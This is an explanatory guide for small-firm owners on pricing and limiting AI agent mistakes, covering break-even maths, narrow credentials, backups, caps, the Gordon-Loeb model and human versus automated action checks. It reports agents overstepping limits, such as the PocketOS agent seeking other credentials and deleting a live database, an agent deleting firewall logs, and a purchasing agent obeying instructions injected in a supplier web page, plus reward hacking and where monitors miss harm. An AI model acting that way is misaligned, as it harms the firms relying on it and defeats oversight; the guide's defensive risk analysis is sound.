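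The owner can test for a mistake like the PocketOS deletion by giving the agent a routine task with a login that doesn't work and leaving a fake, seemingly more powerful login in an unrelated file. If the agent uses the fake login, the firm has learned about the danger for a few dollars. If it doesn't, the owner has some reassurance about that situation, but still has to guess how often it would come up, and the agent may have behaved better because it recognised the test.

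**Near misses** are wrong actions that something stopped before they did harm. They are more common than disasters, so a small firm has some chance of counting them. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the chance that a system fails from the chance that the failure leads to harm. Applied to a year's log, this becomes:

*expected serious mistakes per year = dangerous attempts per year × share that get through*

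Suppose the example firm's agent proposes two badly wrong batch payments a year and the bank's name check stops them. If the owner thinks one such attempt in a hundred would get through, the firm can expect 0.02 mistakes a year, or a yearly chance of about 2%. The owner still has to guess the share that would get through, but can now count the attempts.

That count is probably too low, because a log of blocked actions omits attempts that nobody noticed. Such a log also can't reveal a route on which nothing would block the agent, such as the one at PocketOS. A log should record every action the agent proposes, whether it took effect, what stopped it and when. The timing matters because, as Zhao and colleagues show, if a log records only that harm occurred during a task, nobody can tell whether stopping the agent halfway would have prevented it.

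### Combining a guess with the firm's own record

A Bayesian estimate starts with a guess, called a prior, and adjusts it as data arrive. For an error rate, the owner can write the prior as an imaginary record and then add the real one:

*estimated rate = (imagined mistakes + real mistakes) ÷ (imagined actions + real actions)*

The example firm's 0.04% is the same as one imagined mistake in 2,500 actions. It is also the same as a tenth of a mistake in 250 actions, which makes sense as a calculation even though nobody can make a tenth of a mistake. The shorter imaginary record represents a less confident guess, so real data change it faster. At $400,000 a mistake and 50 actions a year, the two versions give these yearly expected losses for class C:

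| Real record | Confident guess (1 in 2,500) | Tentative guess (0.1 in 250) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| One clean year | $7,800 | $6,700 |
| Five clean years | $7,300 | $4,000 |
| One year with one mistake | $15,700 | $73,300 |

A year without a serious mistake barely changes either estimate, but a single mistake doubles the confident estimate and multiplies the tentative one by nine, to almost the $80,000 a year that the agent brings in. An owner should choose between the two estimates before anything goes wrong, because it is tempting to call a mistake bad luck after it happens.

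The tentative version is more sensible for most small firms, since the outside evidence doesn't justify as much confidence as a record of 2,500 actions would. An owner can add clean rehearsals to the real record, but they count for less. An owner who trusts them half as much as real work might count 200 rehearsals as 100 actions. After a major model update, it makes sense to give the firm's older record less weight in the same way.

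### Why mistakes come in clusters

An agent's mistakes often share a cause, and when they do, many happen at once. The arithmetic so far assumes instead that a mistake in one action doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in another.

The example firm's agent handles about 10 orders, refunds and promises each working day. Suppose someone updates its instructions with the wrong refund rule, and the agent gets every one of these actions wrong for five days. Those 49 mistakes, at $1,500 each, would cost $73,500. If this happens once in five years and the agent makes no other class B mistakes, the average is still 9.8 mistakes a year and the expected annual loss is still $14,700. But the owner would see no class B mistakes for four years and then lose about half a year's profit in one week.

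A clean record is also weaker evidence when mistakes come in clusters. If the main danger is a bad update, the number of updates matters more than the number of actions. A firm whose agent has taken 150,000 actions over three years and come through 12 updates without trouble has only 12 trials. By the rule of three, it can conclude only that the chance of a bad update is below about 25%.

Multiplying error rates is misleading when errors share a cause. If each of ten supplier payments independently had a 0.4% chance of going to the wrong account, the chance of all ten going wrong would be about one in a trillion trillion. But if the agent reads the account numbers from the wrong column of a spreadsheet, that one error misdirects all ten. The same problem arises when a second AI model checks the first. Two models that each miss 1% of errors would together miss 0.01% if their failures were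 unrelated, but could miss nearly 1% if both misread the same invoices in the same way.

Ordinary software has already caused losses like this. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed an update that reactivated old code, and its system lost $440 million in 45 minutes, as Srivastava and Sah recount. Faults can also spread from AI models to their successors. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's training accidentally rewarded mentions of goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained further models on the resulting text, and several of them mentioned creatures excessively. That fault was harmless, but a tendency to round refunds up could spread the same way.

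A small firm can't avoid this by using several agents if they all run on the same model. Using different brands may not help either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. When estimating class B and C losses, an owner should therefore add a few shared causes, such as a bad update or a wrong instruction, to the list of possible events and price each as a single loss.

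### The break-even probability

An owner who has done all this may still believe only that the yearly chance of a class C mistake is somewhere between 0.5% and 10%. That is often enough to make a decision. Instead of asking how likely the loss is, the owner can ask whether it is likelier than the break-even probability, the yearly chance above which a control pays for itself:

*break-even probability = yearly cost of the control ÷ loss it would prevent*

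A control that costs $4,000 a year and prevents a $400,000 loss breaks even if the loss would otherwise have a 1% chance of happening each year. At 50 class C actions a year, that is one mistake in 5,000 actions. The example firm's assumed chance is 2%, so the control reduces expected losses by $8,000 a year, twice its cost.

Few controls remove the whole loss. If this one worked only half the time, it would prevent $200,000 of loss on average, and the break-even probability would rise to 2%, at which the example firm would be indifferent to buying it. A smaller loss also raises the break-even probability. If a deletion would cost $100,000, a fully effective $4,000 control is justified only if the yearly chance of a deletion is above 4%. The firm should spread a one-off cost over the years the control will last, so $9,000 of set-up work that lasts three years counts as $3,000 a year.

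The method works best when the break-even probability falls outside the range the owner finds plausible. With a range of 0.5% to 10%, a $1,000 control that removes the $400,000 loss is clearly worth buying, because it breaks even at 0.25%. A $60,000 control breaks even at 15% and is clearly too expensive. The $4,000 control breaks even at 1%, near the bottom of the range, so it is worth buying for an owner who considers most of the range about equally likely.

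A clean record is a poor reason not to buy a control. By the rule of three, a firm would need about 300 years without a serious mistake to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1%. If the decision is still close, a few tests that try to provoke such a mistake may be worth their cost, but only if a bad result would change what the owner buys. Otherwise the money is better spent on the control itself.

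## Limiting what the agent can damage

A limit keeps working when nobody is watching the agent. Most limits take a small firm only a few hours to set up and add a modest monthly bill, so an owner should work out what they cost before paying anyone to review the agent's work. The main ones follow, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

### Why a written instruction is not a limit

Telling the agent never to delete anything is the easiest precaution, but even a good instruction only makes a deletion less likely. The model reads the instruction as text, along with the customer's email, the latest error message and its other input, before choosing an action. If the agent chooses to delete something anyway, its login still lets it. PocketOS had such a rule, and Crane reports that the agent could explain in writing afterwards which rule it had broken.

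The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance warns that agents may bypass even system-level instructions, which are given before any task and apply to all of them. People other than the owner can also give the agent instructions. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider has no authority to ask for this, but the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

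The owner can tell a limit from an instruction by asking whether another system would block the agent if it tried the forbidden action. If nothing would, the firm has only an instruction, which is worth writing because it is free but doesn't reduce the worst plausible loss.

### Narrow credentials

A credential is the password, key or token that lets the agent into a system. A firm can limit a credential to one project or mailbox, or to certain actions, such as reading and adding records but not deleting them.

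This difference helps explain why Crane and Railway disagreed about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace, a single project or one environment within a project, which differ only in where they give access. Rentier Digital, a personal programming blog, sides with Crane, arguing that Railway did not let customers separate permission to manage web domains from permission to delete data. If the domains belonged to the live product, a token for managing them needed access to the live project, and only a limit on the actions it allowed would have protected the database.

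The blog lists Cloudflare, GitHub, Amazon's cloud service and the payment company Stripe among providers that let customers restrict credentials tightly for free. The main cost is then staff time. If the example firm has ten accounts and each takes half an hour, the work costs $200, and a yearly review costs about the same. If a provider doesn't offer narrow enough restrictions, the firm can change provider, or install and maintain a small program that holds the real key and forwards only permitted requests.

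Narrow credentials slow the agent whenever a task needs a permission it lacks, because someone has to decide whether to grant it. Busy staff may widen the credential and forget to narrow it again. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews its permissions only at launch. In its example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks legitimate because it shows a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

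Setting an end date on every extra permission prevents much of this. The firm also has to cancel old credentials, because a powerful token left in a forgotten file still works after a narrower one replaces it.

### A test copy separate from live systems

A test copy lets the owner try new instructions, updates and large clean-ups where a mistake does almost no harm. Testing delays each change but does not slow routine work. The infrastructure can be very cheap. Grigorev saved only $5 to $10 a month by not keeping his two websites separate. Somebody also has to keep the copy similar enough to the live system for the tests to be useful.

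The separation between test and live systems can break without any visible sign. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that everything seemed normal to Grigorev until his live site began to disappear. The agent may not notice either. Abdelwahab observes that a person knows a test system and a live one are different even when the software treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't know the difference or is mistaken about it.

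Separation should therefore depend on credentials rather than names. The owner can check this in a minute by logging in with the test copy's credential and requesting a live customer record. The system should refuse the request. The test copy also needs its own email settings, or a test run may send invoices to real customers.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup protects the firm from its agent only if the agent's credentials can't change or delete the backup, and if deleting the original leaves it intact. For example, a second account can fetch a copy every night, using a login that isn't stored anywhere the agent can read. This doesn't slow the agent. A backup can't recall a payment or a message, but if the agent deletes records, the firm loses at most a day's worth, plus the time needed to restore the rest.

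Backups often fail long before anyone needs them. The nightly job may stop after a password change, copy the orders but not the attached documents, or produce an encrypted file that only a former employee can decrypt. If an agent slowly corrupts records for a month and the firm keeps copies for only two weeks, every copy will contain the damage. None of these faults is obvious from a list of files with recent dates.

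The only convincing way to test a backup is to restore it. A firm can do this cheaply by rebuilding its test copy from the latest backup every quarter, with any working passwords for live systems removed. It should also keep a few older backups in case the damage began weeks before anyone noticed.

### Caps on spending and bulk actions

A spending cap blocks any payment, order or refund above a set amount. A bulk cap limits how many records the agent can change or delete in a given period. A person has to step in only when the agent would exceed a cap, so the rest of its work isn't slowed. Suppose the example firm sets a $500 cap on class B actions, one in ten of them exceeds it, and each of those takes someone three minutes to handle. The work would take about 12 hours a year and cost about $490.

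A cap on each action does little to limit the damage from repeated actions. Darapaneni and colleagues give an invented example of a purchasing agent with a cap of 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, all within the cap. A bulk cap has the same weakness if it applies to each command, because the agent can repeat the command.

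Daily caps limit repeated mistakes better than caps on each action. In the earlier example of a wrong refund rule, 49 mistakes in a week cost $73,500. A cap of $500 per action would reduce that to $24,500, and a daily cap of $1,500 would reduce it to at most $7,500. The daily cap has to leave room for a normal day's refunds, or staff will spend their time overriding it.

The firm can pay suppliers from a separate bank account that has no overdraft and holds only enough for the week's bills. If that account holds $15,000, a wrong batch payment can take at most that much of the firm's $120,000, though somebody must top the account up every week.

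Caps become useless when someone raises them for one large order and forgets to lower them. Some products that look like caps only send a warning, and a cap that relies on billing data may take effect a day late.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion keeps data recoverable for a set time after the agent deletes them. If the provider offers it, the firm pays only for some extra storage. Otherwise the firm has to build its own version, in which the agent may only mark records as deleted and a weekly job with a different login removes them. The delay hardly slows the agent, but storage takes longer to free up, and customers who ask the firm to erase their personal data have to wait.

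The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A 48-hour delay that starts at 5 p.m. on Friday ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, so a firm that closes for the weekend will find out too late. The delay should be longer than the firm's longest closure, or a deletion should trigger a message to the owner's phone.

Owners also need to check which deletions the delay covers. Railway's delay did not at first cover the route the PocketOS agent used, and it does not cover deletions inside a volume. The name of a safety feature can also mislead. Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators disable certain actions for other users, but when Abdelwahab described it, its two policies restricted public web addresses and public network connections, not deletions.

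### A narrower job

Giving the agent less to do is usually the most expensive limit, because the firm loses part of what the agent brings in. In its summary of the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to deploy agents in stages and restrict them to low-risk tasks. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance's advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

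This advice is too strict for most small firms if it rules out every refund and supplier payment. The agencies wrote for governments and operators of critical infrastructure as well as ordinary businesses, and a failed power grid harms far more people than a failed wholesaler. The advice to start with a few tasks is easier to follow, since the firm can add others after seeing how the agent performs.

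Having staff take over a few dangerous actions from the agent can also be cheap. If staff took back all 50 class C actions and each took half an hour, the work would cost the example firm $1,000 a year. In theory this removes $8,000 of expected loss, which is better value than a backup. The real saving is smaller because staff make mistakes too, and because the agent may still delete something during a task that doesn't involve deletion. Narrowing the agent's job works only if the firm also removes the permissions the agent no longer needs.

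### The example firm with limits in place

Suppose the example firm spends $2,000 a year on separate backups and narrow credentials, made up of $1,200 for storage and 20 hours of staff time. When restoration works, a class C mistake costs $20,000, for example three days without sales ($14,400) and 140 hours of repair work ($5,600). This is more cautious than the $8,800 estimated earlier for a quick recovery. Restoration works 90% of the time, and otherwise the firm loses the full $400,000:

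*average class C loss = 90% × $20,000 + 10% × $400,000 = $58,000*

At a 2% yearly chance of a mistake, expected loss in class C falls from $8,000 to $1,160. The package prevents an average of $342,000 of loss per mistake, so its break-even probability is $2,000 ÷ $342,000, or about 0.58% a year. For simplicity, the calculation assumes the credentials don't make a mistake less likely.

The firm also spends $1,000 a year on caps, which reduce the average cost of a class B mistake from $1,500 to $500. With 9.8 such mistakes a year, the caps save $9,800.

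| Expected loss per year | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| A: reversible actions | $3,800 | $3,800 |
| B: orders, refunds, promises | $14,700 | $4,900 |
| C: irreversible or bulk actions | $8,000 | $1,160 |
| Total | $26,500 | $9,860 |
| Cost of limits | $0 | $3,000 |
| Net value of the agent | $53,500 | $67,140 |

The limits cost $3,000 and save $16,640. Caps save almost ten dollars for each dollar spent, and the backup package saves about three and a half. An owner who looks only at expected loss would therefore buy the caps first, but the backup package protects against the loss that could close the firm.

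The 90% restoration rate is a guess, but the decision doesn't depend much on it. The package would still save $3,800 if restoration worked only half the time, and it breaks even at about 26%. The calculation also treats every class C mistake as a deletion. If half were wrong batch payments, which a backup can't reverse, the package would still save $3,420.

Testing the backup also costs money. If regular tests raised the success rate from 90% to 99%, expected loss would fall by another $684 a year, enough to pay for 17 hours of testing. A four-hour test every quarter would take 16 hours a year, so it would just about pay for itself.

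### The Gordon-Loeb model

The basic rule applies to one control at a time, but Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend in total to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their answer is now a popular rule of thumb that security spending should not exceed 37% of expected loss. The University of Maryland's *Lawrence A. Gordon Directory Page* notes that the Council of Better Business Bureaus recommended the model to small businesses in 2017, and Active Cyber (2026) still describes it as a widely applied benchmark.

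In the model, *L* is the probability of a threat multiplied by the loss it could cause, and *v* is the probability that the threat succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. Expected loss is therefore *vL*. If the firm spends *z* dollars, the probability of success falls to *S(z, v)*, and the net benefit is:

*net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z*

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. That point depends on the shape of *S*. Gordon and Loeb assume that a system with no vulnerability stays safe, that the risk stays the same if the firm spends nothing, and that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Enough money can bring the risk as close to zero as the firm likes but can't eliminate it.

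Two broad classes of function that meet these conditions are *S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β* and *S = v^(αz + 1)*, where α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both classes, the best level of spending is always below about 37% of expected loss (*vL ÷ e*, where *e* is about 2.718).

The second class shows where the number comes from. In that class every extra dollar cuts the remaining loss by the same proportion, so an expected loss of *E* falls to *E × e^(−kz)*, where *k* measures how well the spending works. Setting the saving from the last dollar equal to one dollar gives:

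*best spending ÷ E = ln(kE) ÷ kE*

The right-hand side peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when *kE* equals *e*. It is lower on either side of that point because the firm needs fewer controls if they work better and gains less from buying them if they work worse. For many functions the best share is well below 37%, and in the first class with β equal to 1 it never exceeds 25%.

For the example firm, 37% of $26,500 is about $9,750. If its controls had exactly the effectiveness that justifies spending this much, the firm would still expect to lose about $9,750 afterwards. It actually spends $3,000 on limits, which is only 11% of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb allow the analysis to start from whatever security a firm already has, so the owner can apply the bound again to the remaining $9,860 and justify at most about $3,630 of further spending.

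### Why 37% is not a firm ceiling

The bound depends on smoothly diminishing returns, but limits rarely work that way, since half a backup may be worth nothing. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge assuming no fixed costs, and calculate that a fixed cost of *F* raises the best share to spend by *F ÷ vL*. If the example firm's $2,000 for backups and credentials were all fixed cost, the ceiling would rise from about 37% to 44%, or $11,750.

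For other shapes of *S*, the bound fails altogether. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped the assumption that returns diminish from the first dollar. In one of Hausken's cases, a little spending achieves almost nothing, somewhat more achieves a great deal, and returns diminish only after that. Setting up a backup system can work like this.

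Willemson's own counterexample keeps the diminishing returns. He supposes that a sum *b* buys complete protection and that the remaining vulnerability is *v(1 − z/b)^k*. The best spending can then reach this share of expected loss:

*((k − 1) ÷ k)^(k − 1)*

Gordon and Loeb's smoothness conditions require *k* to be above 2, which allows shares up to 50%. Willemson also has to adjust the function slightly so that the risk never reaches zero, but this doesn't change the result. If he drops the requirement that the second derivative be continuous, *k* can be close to 1 and the share close to 100%. Each dollar then removes nearly the same amount of loss until almost none is left.

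If a single $20,000 control would remove all of the example firm's $26,500 expected loss, the firm would gain $6,500 by buying it, even though it costs 75% of the expected loss. Following the 37% rule would lead the firm to wrongly reject this control, which passes the basic rule. Spending above 37% is a good reason to recheck the estimates, but not to reject a control that passes the basic rule.

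*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, accepts that the rule does not always hold, but says later mathematicians extended the result to a large range of functions. Its practical method, which is close to the basic rule, is to estimate the loss and the vulnerability for each set of information, then spend more wherever the extra spending saves more than it costs. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the model to AI agents and call any spending above a third of expected harm over-insurance, without mentioning the counterexamples. They also concede that nobody has measured the harm an agent's unreviewed actions cause, which an owner would need to know to calculate that third.

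It is also not known which function describes a real firm. A study of email viruses seemed to favour the second class, but Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, finds its evidence remote because the study compared only two families of functions. He also points out that the original assumptions allow a more vulnerable system to end up safer than a less vulnerable one after the same spending, and he adds a condition to rule this out.

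The original model covers a single threat in a single period, but an agent's mistakes can come in clusters. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) extend it to cyberattacks that cluster over time, using a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily makes another more likely. A similar approach might suit agents, but someone would first have to measure how their mistakes cluster.

For a small firm, the most serious problem is that the model assumes risk neutrality, so like the basic rule, it counts only expected loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason, and note that the best level of spending rises as a firm becomes more averse to risk. The example firm's $400,000 loss would be catastrophic. The limits reduce its yearly chance from 2% to 0.2%, which leaves an expected loss of only $800 a year. An owner who could lose the whole business might reasonably pay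 several times that to remove the remaining risk.

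## Deciding which actions to check before they happen

With the limits in place, the example firm still has an expected loss of $9,860 a year, about half of it from mistakes in orders, refunds and promises. Checking actions first could stop some of those mistakes before they take effect. But having a person check costs money each time, so the owner has to decide which kinds of action are worth checking.

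### What one check is worth

The share of wrong actions that a check stops is its **detection rate**. A check can also block a correct action, which is a **false rejection**. For example, a reviewer who misreads an order date may refuse a refund that the firm owes, and someone then has to apologise and send it. The value of checking one action is:

*value = (error probability × detection rate × loss) − cost of false rejections − cost of the check and the waiting*

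The cost of false rejections is the share of correct actions the check blocks, multiplied by the cost of fixing each mistaken rejection. Waiting costs money because the agent can't finish the job until somebody answers, so an order that arrives on Friday evening may sit until Monday.

Suppose a check takes 4 minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour. That time costs $2.67, and adding an eighth for waiting and false rejections brings the total to $3. A 10-minute check costs $7.50 on the same basis.

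Checking all 50,000 actions would cost $150,000 a year, nearly twice the $80,000 the agent brings in, and would take more than 13 hours every working day. The owner therefore has to choose which actions to check, and the case for checking differs greatly between the three classes. The table assumes that a reviewer catches 60% of mistakes.

| Class | Cost of one check | Loss prevented per check, without limits | Loss prevented per check, with limits |
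|---|---|---|---|
| A: reversible actions | $3.00 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| B: orders, refunds, promises | $3.00 | $3.60 | $1.20 |
| C: irreversible or bulk actions | $7.50 | $96.00 | $13.92 |

A person should never check class A actions. In class B, before the firm sets its caps, checking gains only 60 cents per action, or $1,470 a year. Once the caps have cut the average cost of a mistake from $1,500 to $500, each check loses $1.80, or $4,410 a year. Even a perfect reviewer would then prevent only $2 of loss for each $3 spent on checking.

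Class C is still worth checking after the firm has bought its backups. Fifty checks a year cost $375 and prevent $696 of expected loss. The $321 gain is small, but the checks reduce the yearly chance of a $400,000 loss from 0.2% to 0.08%.

These results depend heavily on the detection rate. The lowest rate at which a check pays for itself is:

*break-even detection rate = cost of the check ÷ (error probability × loss)*

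For class C with limits in place, a check costs $7.50 and the expected loss per action is $23.20, so the reviewer would have to catch about 32% of mistakes for checking to break even. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, each check would prevent $3.16 of loss, less than half its cost.

### How many mistakes people catch

Laboratory research on searching for rare things gives some support to the 60% figure. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people missed 10% of targets when these were common and 30% to 40% when they were rare. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices. One reason is that attention drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, found this to be the main cause.

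In many of these experiments, "rare" means that one image in ten contains a target. Only one class B action in 250 is wrong, so each mistake is probably easier to miss. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. But a reviewer who only has to compare two account numbers to check an invoice may do better than someone searching a cluttered X-ray.

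Studies of people supervising agents are less encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twelve employees of a large technology company used an agent that works in a web browser. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, although a person was supervising each one. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart held only two.

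The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a further test with twelve people, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Such a display can still be worth having because faster checks cost less. Halving the time for a class B check would reduce its cost to $1.50, which is still more than the $1.20 in losses the check prevents.

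The reviewer also needs to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A firm should therefore word a request as "refund $480 on an order from 70 days ago; the limit is 30 days" rather than "run refund 20418", which doesn't show the amount or that the order is past the limit.

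Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can let more mistakes through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 test actions for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan tested no real reviewers, so the percentages can't be used to predict error rates in an actual office. But an owner who adds routine approvals to someone's day should consider how much attention they take from the important ones.

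### People against software in Anthropic's study

The largest direct test of such checks comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running most commands. In the newer "auto mode", a second AI model checks each risky command instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the two methods.

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

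The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated checker blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, not from the same people as they tired.

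The software blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the software had allowed. Together they would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the software alone. At their average detection rate, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the software missed, so they seem to have done worse than usual on those cases. Adding a person to approve the commands that a good automated checker had allowed would have achieved very little here.

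Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from users who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety system had already flagged them. Serious harm included damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions where the user approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

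This second comparison is weaker evidence because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. People doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often an ordinary session goes wrong.

The experiment has limits too. Anthropic sells the product that won, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read the request than a programmer whose own database was at risk. The test also measured quick decisions in the middle of other work. That is much more like a bookkeeper approving 200 small actions every day than someone spending ten minutes once a week on a batch of supplier payments, so an owner shouldn't simply replace 60% with 13.6% for class C.

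In a post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. But he points out that the software missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

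### What an automated checker costs and misses

An automated checker can cost very little per action. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for the checker's extra computing on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 12, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Some other uses, including agents run from a script, still defaulted to manual approval, so a firm should check which setting it has.

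Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker with two stages. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip both. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks anything doubtful. A slower second stage examines only what the first blocked, which saves money because most actions never reach it.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The checker's rules forbid the agent from searching for other credentials after a login fails, which the PocketOS agent did before it deleted the database.

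Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. With both stages, the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 8% to 30%.

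The value formula shows why the second stage is worth having even though it lets more mistakes through. Suppose the example firm used a similar checker on class B at 2 cents per action, and each false rejection cost $20 in a late order and a phone call.

| Checker on class B, with caps in place | Loss prevented per action | Cost of false rejections | Software | Value per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
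| First stage only | $1.87 | $1.70 | $0.02 | $0.15 |
| Both stages | $1.66 | $0.08 | $0.02 | $1.56 |

With both stages, the checker would be worth about $3,800 a year, before subtracting perhaps $800 for 20 hours of writing and testing its rules. Having a person check the same actions would lose $4,410. The $3,000 order-checking software from the first section would no longer pay for itself, because it would save only $2,450, half of the remaining class B loss.

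A high rate of false rejections weakens the case for a checker much more than a poor detection rate does. At 0.4% false rejections, the checker covers its running costs if it catches 5% of mistakes. At 83% detection, it stops being worthwhile once it blocks more than about 8% of correct actions. False rejections cost Anthropic's users less than $20 because the agent usually finds another way to do the job, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But an agent wrongly blocked from refunding a customer may have no other way to do it.

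These rates come from programming work, so an owner can't assume they apply to refunds. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the checker on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed most of the actions it should have stopped.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A checker could likewise treat a manager's instruction to "sort out this customer's account" as permission for a large refund. A written rule such as "no refund above $200 unless the message names the amount" leaves less to interpret.

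Good checking software also reduces the value of having a person check. If the software caught 83% of class C mistakes, a person who caught 60% of the rest would prevent only $2.37 of loss per action, and each check would cost $7.50. The person's check saves more than it costs only if the software catches less than about 46% of the mistakes. Until the firm has tested the software on its own supplier payments and deletions, it makes sense to keep the person's check, which takes just over eight hours a year.

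### Paying an employee to stay alert

A further problem is that the owner can see whether an employee clicked "approve" but not how carefully they read. The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business publication. Wharton's Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose careful reading costs a reviewer effort worth 50 cents per action, on top of the hours the firm already pays for, and catches 60% of mistakes. The firm offers a bonus whenever the final result is correct. A careless reviewer still gets the bonus for 99.6% of class B actions, because the agent was right anyway. Careful reading changes the result only when the agent is wrong and the reviewer notices, so it is worth the effort only if:

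*0.4% × 60% × bonus ≥ $0.50*

The bonus must be at least $208, and the firm would have to pay it for nearly every action. If the agent improved until only 0.04% of its actions were wrong, the bonus would have to rise to $2,083, and no firm would pay either amount.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove this in general in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If *p* is the AI's error rate and pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least as fast as *1/p*. Under more complicated pay rules based only on correct results, including random spot checks, the required pay may grow more slowly, but it still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

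Their remedy is for the firm to plant errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If *ρ* is the share of outputs with planted errors and *b* is the bonus, the reward for careful reading depends on *ρ × b*, whatever the AI's own error rate. In their simplest example, the reviewer's chance of correcting an error equals *ρ* multiplied by the value the reviewer places on the bonus.

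If the example firm planted an error in 2% of its class B actions, a bonus of about $42 per catch would make careful reading worthwhile for the reviewer. The firm would plant 49 errors a year and pay for about 29 catches, or roughly $1,225. That total would stay the same if the agent became ten times as accurate.

Paying $208 for each real error caught would cost about the same on average. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only pay based on final results. But the reviewer would earn the bonus only about six times a year and might stop expecting it. The theory also assumes that reviewers know the odds and calculate what their effort is worth. Yin and colleagues tested their method with simulated effort, so nobody yet knows how real employees would respond to the bonus.

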